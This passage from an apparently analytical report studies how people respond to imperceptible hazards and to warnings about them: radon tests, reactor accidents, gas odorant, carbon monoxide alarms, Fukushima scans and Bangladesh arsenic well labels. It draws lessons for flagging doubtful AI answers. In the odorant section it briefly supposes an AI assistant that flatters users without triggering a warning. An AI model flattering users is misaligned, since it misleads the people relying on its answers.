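*Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* (Maier, Hayes and Munday, 2023) reports a Canadian study that found a similar obstacle even though contractors and instructions were available. The researchers offered free radon tests to 1,566 volunteers around Kingston, Ontario, and a third never completed one. Of the 1,046 who did, 527 had readings above the World Health Organization's guideline of 100 becquerels per cubic metre. The researchers followed 370 of these households for up to two years, and 176, about half, said they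 had acted to lower the level. If none of the households that dropped out acted, the share among all those with high readings would be one third. It may be even lower among the general public, since these people had volunteered for a radon study.

After a high reading, the proportion of participants who thought that radon was likely to make someone in their household ill fell by 49 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from the wording of the question. Before the test, it asked what would happen "if" there was radon in the home, and afterwards it asked about the radon that was there. But participants also became less convinced that repairs would reduce the chance of illness, and more of them said that repairs were too expensive. Once they had a real problem, they seem to have judged it less serious and harder to fix.

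These findings qualify the prediction that people respond to a hazard when they get a result for their own case. A result helps most when it comes with a clear threshold and an affordable next step. In Canada, people who said they lacked time or money were much less likely to act. A flag on a doubtful AI answer could fail in the same way if the user can't quickly check the answer.

### Flight, queues and lasting distress

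The accident at Three Mile Island began on Wednesday 28 March 1979, when one of the plant's reactors lost cooling water and its core partly melted. On Friday, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors, misinterpreted a burst of radiation, and some recommended an immediate evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and told everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Over the weekend, other NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel was about to explode. About 140,000 people left the area, although the governor's advice to leave covered a few thousand at most.

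The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that its most serious health effect was mental stress. For most people the stress was brief. Among adults, it was worst for those who lived within five miles of the plant or had preschool children, roughly the same groups the governor's advice had singled out. Parents of small children might have worried most anyway, but the pattern suggests that people were listening closely to officials.

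In September 1987, two men in Goiânia, Brazil, removed the radioactive source from an abandoned radiotherapy machine and sold it for scrap. The dealer who bought it noticed that the caesium powder inside glowed blue, and he shared it with friends and relatives. For about two weeks, the people in the greatest danger handled it without fear, even as some of them fell ill, because nobody had told them what it was. After a physicist identified it as radioactive, residents queued at a football stadium to be screened. Monitors examined about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in only 249. Four people died, but nearly everyone who queued was unharmed and had no way of knowing it without a detector.

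After the larger accidents, distress lasted for years. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected countries, concluded in 2005 that damage to mental health was the largest public health problem caused by the 1986 reactor explosion. People there had reason to be afraid, because radioactive iodine had given thyroid cancer to thousands of people exposed as children. At Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami disabled a nuclear plant in 2011, radiation doses to the public were much lower. Even so, about 15% of adult evacuees who answered a survey the following year had scores that suggested serious psychological distress, compared with around 3% of Japanese adults in normal times. Many had also lost homes, jobs or relatives, so radiation can't account for all of the distress. But a resident without a dosimeter, which records a person's dose, could not tell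 whether radiation had harmed her, and no symptom would show it for decades.

### Why one brought apathy and the other alarm

Blame is the best-supported explanation, partly because people in New Jersey reacted differently to the same gas when it came from different sources. In 1986 the state planned to take soil containing radium waste from an old luminous-paint factory, mix it with clean soil and dump it in a quarry near the rural town of Vernon. The soil gave off radon, but state experts thought the risk would be insignificant. Russell reports that about 3,000 people came to a public meeting and 10,000 to a rally, and that some trained for civil disobedience. They stopped the plan. Caron Chess, who studied the dispute for the EPA, said that the protesters were potentially at higher risk from the natural radon in their own homes, which most of them had very probably never tested for. Sandman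 said that geological radon "has no villain."

Vernon differed from ordinary home radon in other ways. The state considered the risk negligible, so it did not take residents' concerns seriously or involve them in the decision. In the town of Clinton, where natural radon was a serious problem, officials worked closely with residents and kept their trust. The protesters at Vernon could also remove the whole risk at the state's expense, whereas homeowners have to pay for their own repairs. The protesters also had some reason to be wary of the waste. *Health assessment for Montclair/West Orange Radium Site*, by ATSDR, the federal agency that assesses toxic sites, found radioactive contamination in 236 of the 747 homes screened in the area where the soil came from.

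An experiment can hold more constant than a comparison of real events can. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) reports an experiment in which 1,402 homeowners each read one of three invented news stories about radiation in their homes and then said what they would do about it. In one story, the radiation came from sand in the concrete foundations. The sand had covered spent nuclear fuel, someone had used it illegally, and a state official came across as untrustworthy. In another, the sand in the foundations contained natural uranium that nobody had known about. In the third, the radiation came from natural radon seeping from the ground.

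Four questions measured what people intended to do, such as whether they would spend $300 or $3,000 to remove the radiation, and produced a score from 4 to 20. When the sand posed a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000, the average score was 14.7 for the nuclear waste and 11.8 for the natural uranium. Natural radon with a risk of 40 in 1,000 also scored 14.7. An illegal act and a distrusted official therefore strengthened people's intentions to act as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the danger. The story combined blame, nuclear waste and distrust, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The readers also knew that the situation was invented.

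Two smaller findings support this. Hevey describes research in which people felt more threatened when they read that radon "invades" homes than when they read that it "seeps" into them, perhaps because "invades" implies intent. In a Spanish survey, 75.4% of respondents wrongly believed that they could reduce their risk from radon by not living near polluting factories, apparently because many assume that dangerous gases come from industry (Vázquez-Herrero, García-Orosa and López-García, 2025, in *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*).

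People still responded to evidence when there was someone to blame. In the American experiment, some readers of the nuclear-waste story were told that their radiation was 200 times lower than the normal outdoor level, instead of being told the cancer risk. Their score fell from 14.7 to 12.2. A chart that showed their level beside the EPA's action level and some familiar risks had almost as large an effect. Readers of the nuclear-waste story distrusted the state's spokesman, but they trusted an independent university scientist about as much as other readers did. These results qualify the prediction that disclosures involving blame will make people reject even correct AI outputs. Such overcorrection seems likely when people get only bare numbers, but a clear comparison from a trusted outsider may reduce it.

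Conflicting official statements do not always alarm people. At Three Mile Island, talk of evacuation and explosions gave people reason to doubt any reassurance. In Canada, disagreement between authorities about radon had the opposite effect. The World Health Organization advises action at 100 becquerels per cubic metre and Health Canada at 200. One participant with a reading of 185 could not imagine that it was serious, because it was below Health Canada's guideline. When experts disagree, people can choose whom to believe, and they probably choose according to what they stand to lose. A family near a reactor could guard against the worst by leaving for a few days, while the Canadian homeowner could save money by accepting the higher guideline.

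Dread of radiation and cancer cannot fully explain why people reacted more strongly to reactor accidents than to home radon, because radon involves both. New Jersey's officials expected panic over radon for that reason, but residents were indifferent. Reactors, unlike basements, can cause a catastrophe, but that cannot be the full explanation either, because 10,000 people turned out against the quarry at Vernon, which could not explode.

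Vernon is also evidence that people can respond without a sudden event, since nothing had happened there yet. A sudden event probably affects when people act more than whether they care. People have to decide what to do on the day of an accident, but a homeowner who has lived with radon for 20 years can keep postponing a test. The deadline in the Irish letter may have worked by removing the option to postpone, although the trial did not test the deadline separately.

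Among people who already want to act, the effort required explains much of the variation in who does. In Columbus, an order form and a short lesson did more to get these people to act than evidence of danger did. Effort explains much less of the difference between how people respond to radon and to reactor accidents. Evacuating a family takes far more effort than mailing a $7 test kit, yet people near Three Mile Island left in large numbers without being ordered to. They had become convinced that they were in danger themselves and that waiting might be worse, and few homeowners with radon ever become convinced of this.

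### Whether leaving was a mistake

People had good reason to flee Three Mile Island, even though little radiation escaped, because they had to decide before anyone knew how little it would be. Suppose a long weekend with relatives cost a family $300, and the parents would have paid $300,000 to spare their child a serious dose of radiation. Leaving made sense if they put the chance of such a dose above one in 1,000. A higher estimate than that was reasonable when the governor was telling families with small children to go and federal officials were discussing an explosion.

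The NRC's mistakes, not the residents', caused the false alarms. Residents could not measure the radiation or inspect the reactor, so they relied on the people who could. Even those who lived beyond the five-mile line had some excuse for worrying, because officials who had changed their minds about the danger twice in three days could have been wrong about the distance too.

This defence is weaker for people who lived far from the plant, and it does not apply to fear that continued after good measurements were available. Leaving can also do much more harm than the loss of $300. At Fukushima, more than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after a hurried evacuation, and many of them would have been safer staying put for a while.

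Judged by the same rule, the homeowners who never tested did worse. According to the risk information in the American experiment, lifetime exposure to 8 picocuries per litre, twice the EPA's action level, causes about 40 extra cases of lung cancer per 1,000 people. In Columbus, where most homes were above the action level, a test cost $7 and took little effort. Some people had a fair reason to decline. Older residents told the researchers that lowering their radon after decades of exposure would do them little good, and a person who knows she cannot afford repairs gains less from a test. Most of the others had better information about their risk than anyone near Three Mile Island had that weekend, and a much cheaper way to act on it.

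## Signals added to hazards: gas odorant, carbon monoxide alarms and dosimeters

A radon test helps only people who think to order one. For some other imperceptible hazards, companies and regulators have added a signal that reaches people who aren't looking for it. Natural gas now contains an odorant that people can smell, and carbon monoxide sets off an alarm. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese authorities and volunteers measured radiation on people's streets and in their bodies, though residents usually had to seek out the results.

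### Giving gas a smell

Natural gas is mostly methane, which has no colour or smell. In 1937 it leaked into a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing about 300 students and teachers. Gas companies did not routinely add an odorant at the time, so nobody noticed the leak. *Natural gas odorants*, a review by Michanowicz, Leventhal and colleagues (2023), reports that the International Association of Fire Chiefs recommended making "effective malodorants" compulsory within a month of the explosion, and that a federal requirement came later.

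US rules currently require that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect gas at one-fifth of its lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air that can explode. That limit is about 5%, so people should notice the smell when gas makes up about 1% of the air. Companies meet the rule by adding sulphur compounds, typically at a few parts per million. If gas containing three parts per million of tert-butyl mercaptan, a common odorant, makes up 1% of the air in a kitchen, the air contains 30 parts per billion of the odorant. Published detection thresholds for this compound range from 0.029 to 0.9 parts per billion, so the kitchen air contains at least 30 times as much as a person needs to smell it.

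Odorant works well because it goes wherever the gas goes. Residents do not have to buy anything, switch anything on or have thought about gas leaks, so odorant avoids most of the stages at which people give up on radon testing. Regulators also set the threshold in advance, low enough to leave time to get out. Michanowicz and colleagues write that the effectiveness of odorant as a safety measure "cannot be overstated", although they give no estimate of lives saved.

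AI companies cannot simply copy this method. A gas company adds odorant to all of its gas, and the pipes contain the smell until there is a leak. An AI assistant's wrong answers reach users by the same route as its right ones, so marking every answer would not help users tell them apart. To mark only the wrong answers, the company would first have to detect them. The mark would then be an alarm, which would miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones.

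### When the smell fails

Odorant can disappear on its way to the customer. Pipe walls and soil absorb it, and some of it reacts to form compounds with a weaker smell. Gas companies call this odour fade and expect it in new pipes. Some companies treat the pipes beforehand or add extra odorant, but no US regulation addresses the problem. Residents can't notice the fade, because leaking gas without odorant smells like clean air. A resident who has learned to rely on the smell will wrongly take its absence as a sign that there is no leak.

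Sometimes the odorant is present but people can't smell it. *Findings and Recommendations From the Joint NIST—AGA Workshop on Odor Masking* (Rawson, Quraishi and Bruno, 2011) describes a utility where dozens of field staff tested gas from one processing plant and found that much of it had no smell, although instruments showed the right amount of odorant. Masking, in which one chemical overpowers the smell of another, is a possible cause, but nobody has explained the event. In other cases the gas had a sweet or solvent-like smell, which a resident might notice without recognizing it as gas.

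The rule's "normal sense of smell" has no numerical definition either. Sensitivity varies from person to person and tends to decline with age, so an older resident may miss a leak that is obvious to a younger one. Some countries therefore set a minimum concentration of odorant. China requires at least 8 milligrams per cubic metre of one common odorant at the end of the pipeline, according to Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Real‐Time Gas Chromatography System for Ultrasensitive Monitoring of Odorants*. They built an instrument that measures odorant continuously and installed it at seven distribution terminals. An instrument like this would detect fading but not masking, in which the concentration is normal, so a proper check also requires a person to smell the gas.

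Even a strong smell warns only of the danger it was designed for. Regulators chose the odour threshold to prevent explosions, but natural gas can also contain benzene, which causes leukaemia. In *Benzene and other hazardous air pollutants in consumer-grade natural gas in Europe*, Sparks, Kashtan and colleagues (2026) measured leaks from 35 switched-off stoves in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy, analysed the gas, and modelled how much benzene the leaks would add to the air of a typical flat. The median was 0.04 parts per billion, but three stoves leaked enough to exceed the European Union's annual limit of 1.6. The worst, in London, would add about 22 parts per billion, yet the researchers in that kitchen reported no smell.

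London's gas still met regulators' aim of alerting people before a leak could explode. Sparks and colleagues calculated that half of people would smell a leak once methane reached 421 parts per million, or 0.04% of the air, far below the explosive limit. By then, however, benzene could have reached 62 parts per billion, almost 40 times the annual limit. British gas had only about a third of the odorant that national policy describes as typical. Milan's gas had much more odorant and less benzene, so benzene would reach only 0.16 parts per billion before people smelled the leak. A Londoner who smells no gas can reasonably conclude that there is no immediate risk of an explosion, but not that the air is clean. Similarly, if an AI warning were designed to catch invented facts, users could not take its absence as evidence that the AI was not flattering them.

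### Alarms for carbon monoxide

Gas companies cannot add a smell to carbon monoxide because it forms when furnaces, stoves and engines burn fuel incompletely, and the flame destroys any odorant in the fuel. The symptoms are also a poor warning, since victims and doctors can mistake the headache and nausea for flu (Ashley, Berko and colleagues, 2012, *Healthy Homes Issues*). People therefore need a detector, which someone has to install.

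Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing organisation, published the first US standard for home carbon monoxide detectors, UL 2034, in 1992. The standard required detectors to sound before people were exposed to hazardous levels of the gas, and to ignore other gases such as butane. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) hoped detectors would help prevent the more than 200 deaths a year it attributed to carbon monoxide in homes.

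Chicago made carbon monoxide detectors compulsory in 1994, after a whole family died. That December, the city's fire department answered about 3,500 alarms in 48 hours, but only three people went to hospital with possible poisoning. Leer's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Activations* attributes the alarms to a temperature inversion, in which a layer of warm air traps exhaust fumes near the ground. Many detectors were therefore reacting to real carbon monoxide, but at levels that posed little danger.

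The suburbs had the same problem. Bizovi, Leikin and colleagues (1998), in *Night of the Sirens*, collected records of 777 alarm calls to 17 suburban fire departments between July 1994 and January 1995. The departments usually had about three calls a day, but on 22 December they had 128. Outdoor carbon monoxide averaged 3.89 parts per million that day, compared with 0.8 over the whole period. Of the readings crews took inside homes, 30% were zero and 41% were between 1 and 10 parts per million. The departments judged 31% of the calls to be false alarms. People reported illness in 37 calls, or 4.8%.

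The share of these alarms that were false depends on how "false" is defined. If an alarm is real only when someone is ill, 95% were false. But an alarm should sound before anyone falls ill, so this definition would count timely warnings as false alarms. The departments' own figure of 31% is also uncertain. They never found the cause of 51% of the alarms, and a reading of zero does not prove that the air was clean when the alarm sounded, because the family may have opened the windows before the crew arrived.

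### Why most alarms can be false

Like a flag on AI answers, even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose that carbon monoxide is dangerous in one of every 1,000 cases, that a detector sounds in 99% of the dangerous cases, and that it also sounds in 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
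| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. A family that hears one should still go outside, unless they consider the trouble of leaving more than about one-eleventh as bad as being poisoned. An alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 9%, while a silent detector lowers it to about one in 99,000.

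Making the detector more sensitive would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous cases, 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of safe cases would raise the share to about 50%. A second test of the same quality, given only to homes where the first alarm had sounded, would raise it to 91%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two identical detectors in one hallway don't make independent errors, because an inversion can set off both. Asking a second AI assistant to check a flagged answer has the same problem if both systems learned the same mistake.

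### The price of fewer false alarms

UL revised its standard for carbon monoxide alarms in 1995 and 1998. According to a short history of the standard by UL (2005), alarms have since October 1998 had to stay silent for 30 days at 30 parts per million of carbon monoxide and for an hour at 70 parts per million. The length of exposure matters because the gas builds up in the blood. Leer explains that makers aim to warn a healthy adult by the time carbon monoxide occupies 10% of the haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen.

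British alarms follow a similar pattern. According to *Indoor Carbon Monoxide*, a study of council homes in the London borough of Hackney, they must sound after 60 to 90 minutes above 50 parts per million, after 10 to 40 minutes above 100, and within three minutes above 330. Because of these delays, the alarms no longer sound for a brief puff of exhaust but still respond quickly to a dangerous leak.

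With higher thresholds, an alarm can stay silent while carbon monoxide is harming someone. Ashley and colleagues report that pregnant women, infants and people with heart disease are more vulnerable than healthy adults, and that some research has found lasting harm from repeated exposure to levels once considered low. In a petition about alarms, Earthjustice (2024), an environmental law organisation, cites a study of 126 urban counties in the United States that found more emergency admissions for heart disease when outdoor carbon monoxide was higher, even though hourly peaks stayed below 10 parts per million. Traffic also produces other pollutants, so this association does not prove that carbon monoxide caused the admissions. But a person with heart disease could live with 30 parts per million for a month without hearing an alarm, and would probably take the silence to mean that there was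 no carbon monoxide.

Test results differed on how well the redesigned alarms worked. BuildingGreen's *Report Reveals CO Detector Failures* describes a 2002 study of more than 70 alarms from ten brands. Only three brands performed well, sounding consistently at the set threshold regardless of humidity, giving no false alarms and ignoring all 11 other gases in the test. UL bought about 70 alarms in 1999, installed them in its employees' homes, retested them 12 times over four years and found that the vast majority performed exactly as its standard required. However, UL was judging its own standard and reported only on sensitivity, while the 2002 study deliberately created difficult conditions. The results could both be correct, and if so, passing the easier test shows little about how an alarm would perform in a humid kitchen.

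A detector can also wear out without the owner noticing, because a dead sensor is as quiet as a working one in clean air. Leer puts the service life at six to ten years. According to CDC's *New York City's Success*, the city changed its law in 2011 to make owners replace expired alarms promptly. New alarms there must also sound an alert when they expire. Gas odorant has no similar alert to show that it has stopped working.

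### Whether alarm laws saved lives

Laws have put carbon monoxide alarms in many more homes. Hampson and Holm (2017), in *Compliance with Washington State's requirement for residential carbon monoxide alarms*, surveyed staff at a Seattle medical centre before and after the state made alarms compulsory. The share with an alarm at home rose from 37% in 2008 to 78% in 2016. The law took full effect in 2013, when it began to require an alarm at the sale of a home. Among homeowners who had moved in since then, 96% had an alarm, compared with 73% of those who had moved in earlier. Homeowners without an alarm most often said they had not got around to it, a delay that the requirement at sale prevented.

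The alarms also led to more discoveries of carbon monoxide. *Impact of mandatory carbon monoxide alarms* (Wheeler-Martin, Soghoian and colleagues, 2015) reports that after New York City required alarms in 2004, the number of fire department investigations that found more than 9 parts per million indoors rose nearly sevenfold. Nine parts per million is well below the level at which an alarm sounds, so many of these discoveries may have prevented a headache at most. But some must have led people to a faulty boiler before it killed anyone.

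Evidence that the laws reduced deaths is much weaker. American deaths from carbon monoxide, accidental and intentional, fell from 1,967 in 1999 to 1,319 in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Carbon monoxide poisoning deaths down 1999 to 2014* (2016), but Hampson and Holm note that accidental deaths declined at similar rates in states with and without alarm laws. Accidental deaths then rose between 2015 and 2021, again with no sign that the state laws had protected people. Chicago's fire commissioner credited his city's law with a drastic fall in deaths, but ACHR News' *Illinois Considers Making CO Alarms Mandatory* (2005) took his remarks from an alarm manufacturer's statement.

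These comparisons do not show that alarms are useless. Hampson and Holm suggest that people in states without laws were also buying alarms, which would narrow the difference between states. There are also few deaths to compare. Ashley and colleagues put carbon monoxide deaths from consumer products, excluding fires and vehicles, at about 184 a year between 2005 and 2007, or fewer than four per state. If a law halved that number in one state, it would take years to distinguish the effect from chance. Better records would help, and *Fatal Unintentional Non-Fire Related Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, a study of deaths in England and Wales, recommends that coroners record whether the victim had an alarm.

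Alarms may also be missing where people most need them. Portable generators caused about 41% of the consumer-product deaths, and people often run them during power cuts, when a plug-in alarm without a battery does not work. Fifteen of the Seattle respondents without an alarm said they were not at risk, but six of them had at least one fuel-burning appliance.

Reducing carbon monoxide at its source has a better record than warning people about it. As American cars became cleaner after 1975, the rate of accidental deaths from vehicle exhaust fell from 4.0 to 0.9 per million people a year. *National Vehicle Emissions Policies and Practices and Declining US Carbon Monoxide–Related Mortality* estimates that about 11,700 more people would have died from vehicle carbon monoxide if death rates had not fallen. In South Korea, deaths fell drastically when households stopped relying on wood and charcoal,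 according to a study cited in *Global, regional, and national mortality due to unintentional carbon monoxide poisoning, 2000–2021*. Both changes protected even people who didn't know about the danger. Similarly, an AI system that makes fewer errors would help even users who never look at a warning.

When the source of a hazard remains, an alarm is most useful if someone comes to deal with that source. Hackney's housing managers fitted alarms in 22,831 homes, with sealed batteries that tenants could not remove. When an alarm sounded, tenants, unlike homeowners with high radon, only had to report it by phone. The gas network sent someone to make the home safe, and a qualified engineer then investigated within two days.

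People can also rely on alarms that do not exist. According to ANSI's *UL Standards and Engagement Releases Report on the Silent Threat* (2024), a third of American homes have no carbon monoxide detector. Yet UL Standards & Engagement's *Dangerous Assumptions About Carbon Monoxide Putting Americans at Risk* reports that half of Americans do not worry about the gas in public places because they trust that alarms are installed. Among travellers, 46% assume the same of hotels and rented properties. The organisation publishes the alarm standard and has an interest in wider use of alarms, but the mistake can be fatal. In 2013, Daryl and Shirley Jenkins died of carbon monoxide poisoning in a hotel room in Boone, North Carolina. A few weeks later, before anyone had identified the cause, an 11-year-old boy died in the same room.

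### Measuring radiation after Fukushima

The radiation in Fukushima had no smell and set off no siren, so people depended on measurements. Minamisoma, a city 10 to 40 kilometres from the damaged plant, began offering residents free body scans in July 2011. The two-minute scans used a whole-body counter, which detects radiation from caesium that a person has swallowed or breathed in. The city wrote to every household, including evacuees it could trace.

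Nomura, Tsubokura and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Long-Term Strategy for Voluntary-Based Internal Radiation Contamination Monitoring*, report that 19,263 people aged 21 or over took part in the monitoring between October 2011 and March 2015. This was just over a quarter of the city's population before the accident, and a larger share of its adults. Participation varied with age, sex, evacuation history and the radiation level where people lived. In 2013, the city made annual scans compulsory for schoolchildren because parents were worried.

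Volunteers may differ from everyone else, so Nomura and colleagues used the volunteers' results to estimate contamination in the whole city. They calculated that 67% of people had detectable caesium-137 in October 2011 and that almost nobody did after mid-2014. They found that these estimates mostly matched the volunteers' results and concluded that the volunteers were representative. But their model could adjust only for characteristics such as age, sex and address. If worried people were more likely both to book a scan and to avoid local food, the volunteers would have had less caesium than their neighbours, and the model would not have shown it.

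Residents could also compare official figures with measurements by other citizens. Soon after the accident, volunteers founded Safecast, which built Geiger counters that record their location. Volunteers drove around with the counters on their cars and published the readings online for anyone to use. When these readings agreed with the official ones, even a resident who distrusted the government had a sound reason to trust its figures more, because the volunteers had no reason to reassure her. Such agreement is a better basis for trust than a company's or a ministry's reputation. However, people who join such a project are unusually willing to measure things for themselves, so their confidence is a poor guide to how the readings affected anyone else.

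Sato and Lyamzina (2018), in *Diversity of Concerns in Recovery after a Nuclear Accident*, report that scans found no detectable caesium in the vast majority of Fukushima residents, and that radiation in many parts of the prefecture had fallen to ordinary background levels or lower. Public anxiety about health nevertheless remained severe, even among people who had gone home or had never had to leave. The measurements may still have reassured people, who might have been more anxious without them. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not receive a reading.

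A scan also shows only how much caesium is in a person's body on one day, whereas residents wanted to know whether their children would be healthy and whether the town had a future. They had visible reasons for concern as well. In December 2016, radioactive soil and other waste remained at nearly 150,000 collection sites, some in gardens and school grounds. Dismantling the reactors would take 30 to 40 years.

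Some measurements gave people new reasons to worry. Fukushima Prefecture offered thyroid scans to everyone who had been 18 or younger at the time of the accident, and over 300,000 took part in the first round. By 2017, the programme had confirmed 154 cancers. Most experts think radiation is unlikely to have caused them, partly because the doses were low and the cancers appeared too soon. They believe sensitive scanning of so many children found tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, perhaps for years. Scans in other prefectures gave similar results. But this explanation was hard to accept for parents whose child had a tumour, and it could not be proved from a single case.

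Once caesium had almost disappeared from people's bodies, Nomura and colleagues suggested continuing the scans to reduce anxiety. By then, an adult would learn little from a clean result that the city's figures had not already shown, although people may find a measurement of their own body more convincing than an average. Staff could also use the scans to discuss worries that a reading cannot settle. But some residents might take the continued offer of scans as a sign that the authorities still expected to find something.

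## Test results and public disclosure: arsenic, water and food

The body scans in Minamisoma eventually gave residents little to act on, because almost nobody had any caesium left in their body. An arsenic test in Bangladesh is often more useful, because a family that learns its well is contaminated can usually look for a safer one among its neighbours' wells and start drinking from it the same day.

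Water testing protects a family only if someone tests their water, the result reaches them, they believe the tester, and they have a safer source. If each of these four conditions held for 80% of families, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41% (0.8^4).

### Red pumps and green pumps

Arsenic occurs naturally in the groundwater under much of Bangladesh and does not change the taste, smell or colour of the water. Drinking it for years can cause skin lesions, heart disease and cancer. *Knowledge of Arsenic in Drinking-water* (Aziz, Boyle and Rahman, 2006) reports that the lesions may take an average of 23 years to appear. Most rural families drink from tubewells, which are narrow pipes sunk into the ground and fitted with a hand pump. The government and UNICEF promoted these wells in the 1970s to protect people from the microbes in ponds and rivers, and unknowingly exposed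 millions of them to arsenic.

*Impact on arsenic exposure of a growing proportion of untested wells* (George, Graziano and colleagues, 2012) describes the national campaign that followed. Between 2001 and 2004, testers with field kits checked about five million wells. They painted 1.4 million pumps red because the water exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre (µg/L), and 3.5 million green because it did not. Water from a green pump could still contain arsenic at up to five times the World Health Organization's guideline of 10 µg/L.

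The colours were useful because arsenic levels vary greatly between neighbouring wells, so a family with a red pump often lives near a green one. The family can switch to it without buying anything, whereas a homeowner with high radon has to pay for repairs. But the family has to carry water further every day, and may have to ask a favour of someone who isn't a relative.

### What happened when researchers told households their result

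Reddy, van Velden and colleagues (2023), in *Low-cost informational intervention reduced drinking water arsenic exposure in Bangladesh*, ran a randomised trial in the country's rural southwest. They tested the water of 481 households and found arsenic above the WHO guideline in 354. Of those households, 22 dropped out, 169 received the information at once and 163 had to wait a year.

Community workers gave each informed household a leaflet about arsenic, a colour-coded certificate showing its test result, and advice on safer sources nearby, drawn from a map of tested wells. A phone call and a text message followed, and the researchers offered to test another source for free. This cost less than $10 per household. About a month after the visits began, 37% of the informed households said they had changed their water source or started treating their water, compared with 10% of those still waiting.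 The researchers also retested everyone's water.

| Arsenic in drinking water | Informed, before | Informed, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (µg/L) | 149 | 118 | 138 | 139 |
| Median (µg/L) | 143 | 60 | 106 | 90 |
| Households above 50 µg/L | 71% | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| Households above 150 µg/L | 49% | 31% | 42% | 36% |

The informed group's mean arsenic level fell by 21%, while its median, the level in the middle household, fell by 58%. Before the visits, almost half of the group was above 150 µg/L, so the median was just below that, at 143. Afterwards, 44% were at or below 50 µg/L, which put the median at 60. The median could therefore fall by more than half although most households had changed nothing. The mean fell less because nearly a third of the group still drank water above 150 µg/L, and readings in the study went as high as 650.

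Reddy and colleagues also report a larger effect, with informed households having 64% less arsenic in their water than those still waiting, in a regression that adjusted for factors such as the household's starting level and type of water source. This figure probably reflects proportional changes, because regressions that give effects as percentages usually use logarithms, although the paper doesn't say whether this one did. If three households all drink water with 150 µg/L and one moves to a well with 5, the ordinary mean falls by 32%, to 102. The geometric mean, which is the average that logarithms produce, falls by 68%, to 48. Adjusting for the type of source also makes the figure harder to interpret, because the visits may have led some households to change to a different type.

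If harm depends on the total amount of arsenic people swallow, the ordinary mean is the better measure. By that measure, the visits removed about a fifth of the arsenic, which is still a good return on $10.

The households that changed their source after a visit mostly chose safer water, and their mean arsenic level fell from 170 to 76 µg/L. Some of the waiting households also changed source, but their improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Households that started below 150 µg/L showed no significant improvement, although many were over the national limit. The response depended on the arsenic level, whereas homeowners' plans in New Jersey had barely followed their radon readings. This is perhaps because field staff pressed the households with the worst water hardest.

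A second round of visits a year later led more households to change their water source but did not lower their arsenic levels any further. More information could not reduce the distance to a good well or make its owner willing to share it.

### Why more people switched in some places

Chen, van Geen and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts*, followed 11,746 people in Araihazar, a district near Dhaka, where a research team tested wells and stayed for years. Interviewers explained each person's result face to face. In most of the area, the team also fixed metal placards to the pumps and taught villagers about arsenic through songs and skits. Within two years, 58% of people with unsafe wells had switched to another. In a neighbouring area where the national campaign tested wells but provided no further education, only 27% of households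 stopped using unsafe ones. Where UNICEF ran the testing, 38% of people switched.

These areas may have differed in other ways, and the Araihazar team also installed 50 deep wells with little arsenic. The 58% also overstates the benefit because it counts every switch. Only 27% of people with unsafe wells moved to a well that the team or another organisation had labelled or installed as safe, while 23% moved to one that the team had not tested at the start. But urine tests supported what people told interviewers, with arsenic falling by 46% among those who moved to a well identified as safe.

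In places with placards and village education, people with unsafe wells switched to safe ones at 1.84 times the rate found elsewhere, and people with safe wells were about 20% less likely to leave them. Distance had a larger effect. People were about four times as likely to move to a safe well when one was within 50 metres as when the nearest was at least 100 metres away.

General publicity achieved much less. *Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* (Caldwell, Smith and colleagues, 2006) reports two national surveys, from 2000 and 2002. Between the surveys, the share of people who had heard of arsenic poisoning rose from 32% to 63% among men and from 22% to 60% among women, but the share who had changed their water source because of arsenic rose only from just under 2% to between 3% and 4%. Most wells were still untested, so most people had no reason to think the warnings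 applied to their own. When asked why they did not treat their water, 57% said they did not know what to do.

Aziz and colleagues interviewed members of 2,800 households in another district and found a similar pattern. People who had heard about arsenic from more sources, such as radio, officials and neighbours, knew more about the diseases it causes but were no more likely to have switched away from a red well. Reddy and colleagues cite this as evidence that awareness does not change behaviour unless people also have a result for their own water. The study supports that claim only loosely, because 39% of the households were using a well with a red pump and so already had a result. Still, both the study and the national surveys fit the prediction that general warnings change little.

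There is less evidence on whether people believed the testers. About a third of respondents in the 2002 survey said they did not treat their water because they thought their well was free of arsenic, but few had a test result that they could have disbelieved. Reddy and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which villagers were about as likely to switch wells when an outsider tested their well as when someone from their own community did.

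### Labels that were wrong, missing or worn away

A wrong label can be worse than none, because it may lead people to abandon safe water. Reddy and colleagues cite a survey in Araihazar of households whose wells were safe but had the wrong label or no label at all. Nearly two-thirds of these households abandoned the safe well and installed a new one, which might have contained more arsenic.

Field kits inevitably mislabelled some wells. When Chen and colleagues compared the campaign's colours with laboratory tests of 799 wells, 88% agreed, and most of the errors were unsafe wells painted green. Testers can avoid these errors by letting the chemicals react for 40 minutes instead of 20, but this produces more false alarms. George and colleagues found that village workers who waited 40 minutes missed only four of 305 unsafe wells but flagged 163 of 490 safe ones. About 35% of their red labels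 were therefore wrong, and each wrong label removed a well that a neighbour could have used. George and colleagues still preferred false alarms to misses, and almost all of the false alarms came from wells between 10 and 50 µg/L, where evidence of harm was growing.

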